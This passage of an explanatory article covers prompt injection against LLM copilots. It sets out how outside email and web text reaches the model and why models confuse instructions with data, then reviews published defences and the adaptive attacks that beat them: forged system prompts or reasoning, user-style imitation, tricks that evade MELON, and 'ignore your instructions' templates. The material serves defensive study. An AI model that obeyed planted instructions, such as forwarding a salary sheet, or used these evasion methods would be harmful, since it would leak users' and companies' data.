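# Prompt injection in LLM copilots: why it remains unsolved, and how attackers learn hidden prompts and data flows

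## How a copilot builds its prompt and where outside text gets in

A copilot is an assistant built on a large language model. It works inside a user's applications with that user's access rights. It can search the user's mail, files and chats, answer questions about them, and often act on the user's behalf, for instance by sending a message or creating a calendar entry. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in text that the assistant will process, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user or developer. The attack was named in 2022, and nobody has yet found a complete fix.

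How the attack works depends on how a copilot assembles the text it gives the model. Suppose an employee asks her company's copilot about the leave policy. Her mailbox contains an email from a stranger outside the company, and her files include a confidential salary sheet that she is allowed to read but most of her colleagues are not.

### From the question to the answer

Microsoft describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot handles a question in its documentation for administrators. The user types the question into an application such as Word. The copilot software first searches the company's data for relevant material through an interface called Microsoft Graph and adds what it finds to the prompt, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It then sends the enlarged prompt to the language model, which generates a response. According to Microsoft, the software post-processes this response by making further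 calls to Graph, running security and compliance checks, and generating commands for the application. It then shows the user the answer.

The language model sits in the middle of this path and only takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces more tokens. The text it can draw on at one time is its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for developers who use its Claude models, compares the window to a working memory, separate from the much larger body of text used to train the model. Everything in a request counts towards the window: the developer's instructions, every message so far, documents, images, the results of earlier searches, and the answer the model is writing.

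Current Claude models accept up to a million tokens. AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, estimates that this is roughly 555,000 words, or about a year of one person's chat history. A copilot therefore has room for a lot of text by many authors. That text also tends to stay in the prompt, because in the standard arrangement Anthropic describes, each new turn sends the model the whole earlier conversation again, including its own answers. This continues until the context window fills up and the software has to drop or summarise something.

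The developer normally places the system prompt at the start of the context window. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the developer's instructions on the model's role, safety policies, output format and tool use. Users do not normally see it. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session with Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, in which the system prompt takes up 4,200 tokens and loads before anything else.

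The user's question, the retrieved documents and the rest of the prompt follow the system prompt. The model receives all of this as one continuous stream, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, although developers often draw the parts as separate boxes. Special markers divide the stream into roles: the system prompt, the user's turn, the model's own reasoning, its replies, and material that a tool has brought in from outside. Developers intend the system prompt to outrank the user, and they intend the model to use outside material as information without following any instructions in it, but models do not reliably keep instructions and data apart.

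### How retrieval chooses what goes in

A company stores far more text than a copilot can usefully give a model for one question, so the software has to search for text to include. This step is called retrieval. One common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings have lists that are close together. The software computes embeddings for the stored documents in advance and keeps them in an index. When a user asks a question, the software computes the question's embedding, finds the nearest entries in the index, and copies the corresponding text into the context window.

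A usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which Nayan and colleagues use to compare users' queries with one another. For a question with embedding $q$ and a document with embedding $d$ it is

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

that is, the products of the matching numbers, added up and then divided by the lengths of the two lists treated as arrows. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the employee's question has the embedding (3, 4) and the leave policy has (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A canteen menu at (4, −3) scores 0 and stays out.

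Microsoft uses an index of this kind alongside ordinary keyword search. Its documentation gives the example of a user looking for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The search also matches related words such as "elated" and "excited", so it can find the email even if it doesn't contain the word the user had in mind. The ranking also uses signals about the user's close colleagues. The index covers the user's mailbox and common document types, and it returns an item only to someone who already has permission to open it.

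That permission rule, per-user data segregation, governs who may read a text, regardless of who wrote it. Cosine similarity is calculated from content, so a stranger's email about leave policy can score as high as the policy itself. The permission rule also counts that email as the employee's own data, because she received it and may read it.

Besides emails, Copilot can draw on files, chats, meetings, the web, and anything the user attaches to a question, according to Microsoft's current user guide. It can also remember the user's preferences and past work. For users with the paid licence, Copilot's access to work data is on by default. If an employee turns it off, Copilot still draws on the web, her attachments and her stored preferences, so outside text can no longer enter through her mailbox but can still enter by other routes.

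### When the output is an action

Besides text for someone to read, the model can produce a tool call, which is a request for software to do something such as search, send an email or run code. OpenAI describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a weather lookup with "Paris" as the location. The application runs the corresponding code. It then sends the result to the model in a second request. The model replies with text or with more tool calls, and the process can repeat until the task is done.

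The model outputs tokens, and the application treats some of them as requests and carries them out with its own authority, which in a copilot is the employee's. The model never accesses the calendar or the mail server directly. If the employee asks the copilot to book the leave as well as explain it, the model outputs a call with the dates and the application creates the calendar entry.

Tools also add text to the context window. Their descriptions go into the system message, so the window includes a list of what the copilot can do. Each tool call then adds its result as text, and a web search can return text from anyone who has published a page.

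### The attack and its name

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was asked to translate a sentence and instead followed an instruction inside it. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison named this attack prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He pointed out that it was a security problem because developers were already building products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever text a user typed. The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a program pastes a user's input into a command and the input contains a command of its own. Within days, users got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work, to make threats and repeat its instructions.

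In these early cases the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described an attack they called indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker needs no access to the assistant. If an assistant retrieves documents, an attacker can plant instructions wherever it is likely to look. They tried this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, and found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They also described attacks by email, in which the attacker sends a message to someone whose assistant processes their mail.

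The division between direct and indirect injection is now standard, but sources define it in two ways. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, define it by channel, with direct injection arriving in the user's turn and indirect injection in content the assistant takes in while working. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, emphasizes who the attacker is. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim.

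The two criteria usually give the same answer. They differ in a case that Greshake and colleagues describe, where a user copies text containing a hidden instruction from an attacker's website and pastes it into the chat. Judged by channel, this is a direct injection, although the user is the victim. The channel is the more practical test, since software can record how a text arrived but not what its author intended. A direct injection need not be malicious. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, includes cases where a user triggers unexpected behaviour by accident.

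Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, the attempt to get a model past its own safety restrictions. OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but Willison (2024) objects to that usage. In his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, while jailbreaking is an attack on the safety filters built into the model. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) gave up a view close to OWASP's after an argument online. Willison's distinction is the useful one for a copilot, because a model that resists every jailbreak could still follow an emailed instruction to forward the salary sheet. Forwarding documents is part of the assistant's job, so safety filters aren't designed to refuse it.

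System prompt extraction differs from both in that the term describes a goal, which is to recover the hidden instructions word for word or in substance. Injection is one means to it. Willison's first post already included an example in which GPT-3 revealed its prompt, and NIST classifies the practice as information extraction, alongside the theft of documents from the context window. Nayan and colleagues caution that success at one of these objectives does not establish success at another. For example, if a copilot recites its system prompt on request, that does not show it would also forward a file.

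### What the window holds when the employee asks

Suppose the stranger's email discusses annual leave at some length, and the salary sheet lists each person's leave balance beside their pay. Because both resemble the employee's question, retrieval selects them along with the policy, and all three are in the context window when the model begins its answer.

| Text in the context window | Who wrote it | Who may read it |
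|---|---|---|
| System prompt, with descriptions of the tools | The copilot's developer | The developer; hidden from the employee |
| The question about leave | The employee | The employee |
| Earlier turns of the chat | The employee and the model | The employee |
| Stored preferences and memory | The copilot, from her past use | The employee |
| The leave policy | The personnel department | All staff |
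| The email about leave | A stranger outside the company | The employee and the stranger |
| The salary sheet | The finance department | The employee and a few colleagues |
| Results of tool calls, such as a web search | Whoever wrote the pages found | Anyone, if the pages are public |

The employee may open every item in the table that retrieval fetched, but that doesn't mean the copilot should follow instructions in those items. In the threat model that Narisetty and colleagues set out, the system prompt is trusted, the user's own input is trusted with some reservations, and everything else is untrusted, including email, files, memory and tool results. The personnel department's policy is therefore untrusted, like the stranger's email. The salary sheet is also untrusted as a source of instructions, although it is the item the company most wants to protect.

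The stranger has no account at the company and cannot open the copilot. The stranger only sent the email, which went from the mailbox to the context window by the ordinary route. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) documented the same route in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

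## Why a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack that exploits a similar weakness in databases and that programmers know how to prevent. Suppose the company's leave system has a search box for surnames. The program puts whatever the user types between two quotation marks in a command written in SQL, a language for querying databases. An attacker can type a quotation mark to end the surname early. The database then treats the rest of the input as part of the command, which could make it return the whole staff table.

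A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command first, with a placeholder for the surname. The database parses the command, using SQL's grammar to work out which parts are operations and which are values. The program supplies the surname only after this structure is fixed, so if an attacker types a command into the box, the database treats it as a surname to search for. Narisetty and colleagues point out that fixing the structure solved SQL injection, whereas better recognition of malicious queries did not.

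A copilot cannot use the same fix, because natural language has no grammar that marks a sentence as a command or as data. "Please send the figures to the address below" is an instruction if the employee types it, but data if it appears in an email she wants summarised. A developer can leave a placeholder in a prompt and insert the email later, but the model still receives the completed prompt as one stream of text, and no parser has determined beforehand which parts are instructions.

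In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that a database handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, training models to prefer real instructions and marking outside text as data all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix.

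He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures and LinkedIn among the organisations that lost data.

The NCSC's argument explains why nothing enforces the boundary between instructions and data, but it does not show how badly a model must perform without enforcement. A system that only predicts tokens can still learn to respond differently to an email than to its user, and models often do. Whether they could ever learn to do this perfectly is a separate question.

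### The inseparability theorem

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) offer a proof that a language model cannot be guaranteed to tell instructions from data. They consider a model that receives trusted instructions followed by untrusted text. Some of its outputs are control decisions, such as refusing a request, allowing a tool call or writing to memory.

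A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, using the same conversion table for the entire context window. The word "send" therefore gets the same numbers in the system prompt as in a stranger's email, and those numbers don't show who wrote it. Pant and colleagues compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that 61.5% to 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on the model's vocabulary.

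The model then passes these lists of numbers, or vectors, through a series of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention updates the vector at one position with a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions. If $c$ is the position at which the model is about to make a control decision, the mixture is

$$\tilde h_c=\sum_{j\in T}\alpha_{cj}Wh_j+\sum_{j\in U}\alpha_{cj}Wh_j$$

Here $T$ is the set of trusted positions and $U$ the set of untrusted ones, $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W$ is a matrix learned in training, and the weights $\alpha_{cj}$ add up to one. The stranger's email affects the decision through the second sum. Setting that sum's weights to zero would remove this influence, but the copilot could then no longer use the email to answer a question.

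A defence inside the model must therefore work out from the vectors which text to trust. The best possible result depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the vectors that the two kinds of text produce. If trusted text produces the vector $z$ with probability $P(z)$ and untrusted text produces it with probability $Q(z)$, then

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_z|P(z)-Q(z)|$$

The distance is 0 if both kinds of text produce every vector equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same vector. Suppose that trusted and untrusted text are equally common. The best guess for any vector is whichever source produces it more often, and the probability that this guess is wrong is

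$$P_e^*=\tfrac12\sum_z\min\big(P(z),Q(z)\big)=\tfrac12\,(1-\text{TV}(P,Q))$$

With a TV of 0.98, the lowest error possible for any detector that relies on the same vectors is ½ × 0.02, or 1%. That figure is an average over the text the two sources normally produce, but an attacker can search for text whose vectors look trusted. If the search reduced TV to 0, even the best detector would be guessing at random. Pant and colleagues expect attackers with more computing power to get closer to 0, but do not prove it.

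Finally, training covers only a finite number of the endless ways to write a request. People can rephrase it, translate it, put it in a character code, or add a meaningless string at the end. Correct behaviour on the versions covered in training does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside such a model can guarantee what they call semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if its control decisions depend on what untrusted text means and never on how the writer encoded it.

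### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out a guarantee, as Pant and colleagues say, but a model could still fail very rarely. Its argument about training would apply to almost any system that learns from examples. It shows that training cannot certify a model, but it does not identify an input that makes a given model fail. In their experiment, Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small models. Both models refused all five, although the wording and length of their answers changed. For real failures, they cite work from 2023 that used automated search to find meaningless strings that made models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

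The theorem also assumes that trusted and untrusted text produce overlapping vectors in the later layers. This is true of the initial embeddings, because the same token always gets the same vector. In later layers, each vector also reflects the token's position and the surrounding text, so the two kinds of text could in principle separate completely. Pant and colleagues measured the distance between system prompts and user messages inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The two groups moved apart in the early layers and partly back together towards the end. This only weakly supports the assumption, because the statistic they used can be small even for groups that do not overlap. System prompts also differ from user messages in subject and style, not only in who wrote them.

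Ye and colleagues provide more direct evidence that models confuse sources. They wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to identify the marker from the model's internal vectors. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the marker's effect on those vectors. The researchers then marked text written in the style of a user as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's. This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an assistant upload a secret file, the success rate was 2% when the model's internal representation of the injected command least resembled that of user text, and 70% when it most resembled it.

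Pant and colleagues warn that an attacker can forge role markers by typing them into a document. A common defence is to use software to keep the real markers out of outside text, but Ye and colleagues found that an attacker does not need them. Imitating the user's style, or stating that the text comes from the user, has a similar effect.

A more serious gap lies in the security property itself. Semantic-faithful control allows a control decision to depend on the meaning of untrusted text, but not on its encoding. A copilot that forwards the salary sheet whenever an email asks for it, in any language or phrasing, fully satisfies this property because it treats every version of the request alike, yet it is completely insecure. The theorem alone does not cover an injection that works by persuasion. The error formula is more relevant there, because a copilot that cannot perfectly identify trusted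 text cannot perfectly follow a rule to obey only trusted text.

The theorem does not cover designs whose architecture enforces the separation between instructions and data. Such a design could process instructions and outside text in separate encoders that interact only through a restricted interface. It could also prevent certain positions from using information from untrusted ones, or attach a permanent source label that the text itself cannot alter. The theorem also does not cover systems in which software outside the model makes the decisions about tools.

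### Measuring the separation

The theorem gives no failure rate for real models. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure one without staging an attack. The test contains 9,160 tasks, each paired with an unrelated question that has a one-word answer. In one task, the model must judge the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the extra question asks what a group of crows is called. The researchers run the task once with the question among the instructions and once with it in the passage. If the second response contains the word "murder", the model has answered a question that it should have treated only as part of the text to analyse.

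The separation score is based on the tasks in which the model answers a question placed among the instructions. It is the share of those tasks in which the model does not answer the same question when it is placed in the data. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it still answered the question in about 79% of those tasks. The utility score is the share of questions that the model answers when it is supposed to.

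| Model | Separation: untreated | Separation: best prompt | Separation: fine-tuned | Utility: untreated | Utility: best prompt | Utility: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | not tested | 83.3% | 96.6% | not tested |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 74.0% | 51.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 15.3% | 30.1% |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% | 67.8% | 62.3% | 50.0% |

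A carefully worded prompt greatly improved GPT-4's ability to separate instructions from data, though GPT-4 had also helped write the test, which may have favoured it. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) improved separation in every open model but reduced their utility by more than a quarter on average. Greater capability alone did not improve separation, since GPT-3.5 scored 56.6% without either method, well above GPT-4.

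The untreated scores probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's turn, and developers train models to respond to the user's turn. All of these models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Later researchers have used the same method to test changes to the model itself.

### Building the boundary into the model

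In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed the embeddings of data tokens. The application labels each token as instruction or data, and the model rotates each data token's embedding by 90 degrees, taking its numbers in pairs and turning each pair $(a,b)$ into $(-b,a)$. An embedding of (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), which has the same length and a cosine similarity of 0 with the original. "Send" in the employee's question and "send" in the stranger's email therefore enter the model as different vectors.

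The researchers trained several open models this way on ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of the same models without the rotation. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as the kind of separation their theorem calls for. With ASIDE's rotation, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens in Llama 3.1 8B with 100% accuracy from the first layer. Yet on one benchmark, attacks still succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% without the rotation. Evidently a model can distinguish instructions from data internally and still follow instructions planted in the data.

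*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) describes a defence that also restricts attention. Software assigns every token to one of four classes: the system prompt, the model's own output, the user and other permitted content, or untrusted sources. The model adds a learned number to each attention score according to the tokens' classes, and a strongly negative number keeps it from drawing on untrusted text. On three sets of attacks unlike those in training, the success rate was at or near zero for all four models tested. Attacks optimised with full access to the weights of a Llama model succeeded about 1.5% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for the undefended model. Switching off the attention penalty removed most of the protection.

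These figures are less encouraging for a copilot than they look. In the training examples and the test set drawn from them, only the injected sentence was labeled untrusted, while the document around it counted as permitted content. A copilot's software can detect that an email came from outside the company, but not which sentence is the attack, so it would have to label the whole email untrusted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate text labeled untrusted just as strongly as injected text. The employee could then hardly get a useful summary of the email.

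In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep untrusted text readable to the model. Each layer of a model contains many attention heads, which compute their own weights and tend to specialise. Training gives each head its own gates, which scale its attention to trusted and untrusted text. If a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injected command, a gate of 0.1 on untrusted text and 1 on trusted text cuts the command's share from 50% to about 9%. Other heads can still attend to the email's content.

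They tested the gates on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, using an attacking model that had learned by trial and error to write injections. Its best success rate was 97% against the original model, 85% against a version fine-tuned to ignore injections and 10% against the gated version. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. These are strong results against an attack designed to adapt to its target, but attackers who had the model's weights still exceeded a 50% success rate with only about three times the computation they needed against the original.

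The gates also reduced performance on some tasks. On one demanding set of agent tasks with no attack present, the gated Llama completed 18.3%, compared with 33.7% for the original. When asked to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 3.1% of the instructions with the gates and 11.0% without. When Shilov and colleagues adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, the model largely lost the ability to make tool calls, which a copilot needs.

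### When the user wants the email followed

Nobody wants the surname box in a leave system to issue commands, so a parameterised query loses nothing useful by treating its contents only as data. But the employee may want her copilot to follow instructions in an email that someone else wrote. For example, she may tell it to deal with a message from the personnel department that asks her to reply with her preferred dates and copy in her manager. Shilov and colleagues give the example of installing a software package, where the assistant also has to follow someone else's instructions.

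Even a model that correctly identified the author of every token could not tell from authorship alone which requests to follow, because that also depends on what the user has asked for. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave a small Microsoft model the role of an email assistant and asked it to summarise a colleague's message about a team event. The message also asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent one. This was a mistake because the system prompt had forbidden it to act on requests in emails. But the request was harmless, and a user who had asked the assistant to handle routine replies would have wanted it to send the same confirmation in response to the same email.

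Two emails can also be almost identical and still call for opposite responses. For example, the personnel department might ask the employee to send her leave dates to a new address, and an attacker might send the same message with a different address. A rule that blocks all requests in emails would block the genuine one, while a looser rule would give the attacker a template to copy.

Permission can also cover only part of a message. Suppose the stranger emails to ask how the company handles unused leave and, in the next sentence, asks for the salary sheet as background. If the employee tells the copilot to answer the stranger's questions, she probably means the first request and certainly not the second. Both requests have the same author and would carry the same source label, so the copilot has to infer the limits of her permission from an instruction that doesn't mention the salary sheet.

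## How far filters and training reduce successful injections

A copilot cannot always tell what its user has authorized, but developers can make hostile instructions less likely to succeed. They can screen an email before the model receives it, delete suspicious sentences, mark the text as coming from outside, or train the model to ignore instructions in such text. These measures often reduce the attack success rate to a few percent on standard tests, but the rate usually rises again once an attacker studies the measure and designs around it.

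### Screening and cleaning the incoming text

An injection classifier is a model that estimates whether text contains an attack. Developers train it on labeled examples of ordinary text and known injections. When the copilot retrieves the stranger's email, its software runs the classifier on the text. If the resulting score exceeds a chosen threshold, the software withholds the email or replaces the copilot's answer with a refusal. Microsoft uses such a classifier to filter what it calls cross-prompt injection attacks, but the EchoLeak email got past it.

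A company can put a classifier in front of any model without changing the model, but the classifier's threshold is hard to set. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile, and a classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages. Out of 10,000 emails, it will flag about 100 harmless ones and probably the one attack. A higher threshold would flag fewer harmless messages but let more attacks through.

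Detectors that score well on standard benchmarks can still miss many attacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite Attention Tracker, a detector that ranked every attack as more suspicious than every harmless text on such benchmarks. On another benchmark it missed 69% of attacks, and it missed all of them once the attackers changed only the separators around their text.

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed deleting the attack and keeping the rest of the document. Their filter is a small language model that receives the user's request with the untrusted text and writes a cleaned copy for the main model. They reasoned that injections are easy to spot because they are commands. But deleting every command would damage many harmless documents, such as an email in a standard test that contains a to-do list for the week. The researchers therefore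 trained the filter on harmless and attacked texts, each paired with the correct cleaned version. Because the filter also sees the request, it can learn to delete only the commands that don't belong to the task.

Averaged over several benchmarks, DataFilter cut attack success from over 40% to 2.2% and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about 1%. With PromptArmor, which uses a general-purpose OpenAI model to find the injection, 5.9% of attacks still succeeded and performance fell by 4.1%. The attacks were hand-written templates, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions or faking the end of the conversation. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that a program optimises against the filter, and they accept that the most sophisticated attacks may defeat it, as with all existing defences. They also assume that an assistant should never follow instructions in outside text,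 which would rule out the employee's request to deal with the personnel department's message.

### Marking the text and training the model to respect the marks

Spotlighting keeps the email's text but marks it, either with special delimiters around it or with a marker between its words. The system prompt tells the model to treat marked text only as information. The marks can also go around the trusted text, with an instruction to pay it extra attention. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the request comes last in the context window. Both methods require changes only to the prompt and depend on the model to follow it.

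Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks outside text. In a typical training example, lower-ranking text contains a request that conflicts with a higher-ranking one, and the training rewards the model for following the higher-ranking one. The model still answers user requests normally when they are compatible with the system prompt. This training left large gaps in an early model, GPT-4o-mini. According to Narisetty and colleagues, existing attacks that had not been adapted to this defence scored 0.68 and 0.75 against the model on two benchmarks, where 1 is complete success.

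StruQ, short for structured queries, combines marking with training. Ordinary software puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data in separate sections of the prompt, using reserved markers, and removes any copies of those markers from the data. The developer then fine-tunes the model on prompts in this format. Some examples have an extra instruction planted in the data section, and the developer trains the model to respond only to the instruction in the trusted section.

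SecAlign uses the same two sections but trains on pairs of answers. For each prompt with a planted instruction, one answer follows the user's request and the other follows the planted instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second, so the model also learns which answer to avoid. Meta SecAlign, a later version, applies the method to assistants that use tools.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

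An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or optimises against a particular defence. Researchers had tested most published defences only against fixed collections of older attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of these defences against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One member, Chawin Sitawarin, had also helped develop StruQ.

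Their attacks share a basic loop. The attacker proposes candidate injections, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the most promising ones to produce the next batch. The team ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help.
- Reinforcement learning updates an attacking language model according to how well its suggestions work.
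- Search methods have a language model rewrite the best attempts so far, in the manner of a genetic algorithm.
- Human testers, more than 500 of them in an online competition, relied on their own ingenuity.

The original papers on most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. When the team ran the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistants that use tools, they succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching. The published attack success rate for Meta SecAlign on that benchmark was 2%.

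| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO (against jailbreaks) | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | Trains the model on attack examples | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on separate sections | Every case tested |
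| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on pairs of answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify incoming text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies incoming text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

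The results show why each defence failed, but they can't be used to rank the defences, because the team followed each defence's original test where it could and those tests differ. Sandwiching emphasises the user's task, so successful attacks presented the hostile action as a step the task required. Attacks on StruQ imitated a system prompt inside the data section, without needing the reserved markers. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge a text's source by its style. The classifiers missed injections that read like routine office procedure, and a threshold low enough to catch them would have flagged many genuine messages.

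MELON failed for a different reason. It runs the assistant a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the assistant makes the same tool call in both runs, instructions in the tool results probably caused it. An attacker who knew this could add a condition that cancelled the hostile instruction whenever the assistant was only summarising, so that the second run would not make the hostile call and MELON would find no match.

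Some of these conditions favoured the attacker. The search attacks on classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger emailing a company would not see. The researchers also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether an attack existed. The human testers, however, had only limited feedback and still produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. On a subset of scenarios given to both, the search program succeeded in 69% and the human testers collectively succeeded in all of them. Because the human result combines the attempts of hundreds of people, it gives little indication of any one attacker's chances.

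Other researchers found similar results for the fine-tuned models. Narisetty and colleagues report that Jia and colleagues raised attack success against StruQ to between 0.80 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attack success against SecAlign was somewhat lower, at 0.46 on one benchmark and 0.88 on another.

Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters did not stop their attacks either. They still consider classifiers useful because these are easy to install and block some simple attacks.

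### Training against an attacker that learns

StruQ and Meta SecAlign train on attacks that the developer prepared beforehand, an approach that research on image recognition had already shown to be weak. According to Nasr and colleagues, the only method that made image recognition models meaningfully robust was to generate new attacks against the model during training, and it protected only against the kinds of attack it included.

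OpenAI now trains its models in roughly this way. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company built for this purpose and uses only internally. Each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a web page. GPT-Red plants an injection there and is rewarded if the defending model makes the specified mistake. The defending model is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's original task, so it cannot do well by refusing everything. Both models improve together, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6.

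In scenarios unlike those in its training, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people were more effective than their automated search. An early version of GPT-Red also discovered a type of attack that forges the target model's reasoning. The attack worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary capability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

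GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of direct injections from GPT-Red, one of OpenAI's automated attackers. Indirect injections matter more for a copilot that reads email from strangers, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that these succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, about 75 times as often. Both figures come from automated attackers in the same OpenAI programme that trained the model, so an attacker with a different approach might succeed more often.

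### What repetition adds

Single-attempt success rates understate the risk from attackers who can try again. Narisetty and colleagues quote results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. The test placed indirect injections in programming tasks using Shade, an adaptive attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

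If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$P_n=1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.047$, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, and the gap is much wider at a hundred attempts than at ten.

The likeliest explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that 63% of scenarios are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success at each attempt, and that the rest always resist. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.63 × 0.075, or 4.7%. For ten attempts it is

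$$0.63\times\big(1-0.925^{10}\big)\approx 0.34$$

and for a hundred it is almost exactly 63%. This simple model comes very close to all three measurements, although three numbers cannot prove that the scenarios really divide so neatly. Success rates spread over a range could produce a similar curve.

An average of this kind can overstate or understate a company's risk. In the model's vulnerable scenarios, an attacker who tries ten times succeeds at least once in 54% of cases, and one who tries a hundred times almost always succeeds. In the other scenarios, the same kind of attack fails however often the attacker repeats it. The company doesn't know which group its copilot belongs to. A resistant scenario may also stop being resistant, because an attacker who has failed a hundred times can switch to another method.

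### Success rates reported in 2026

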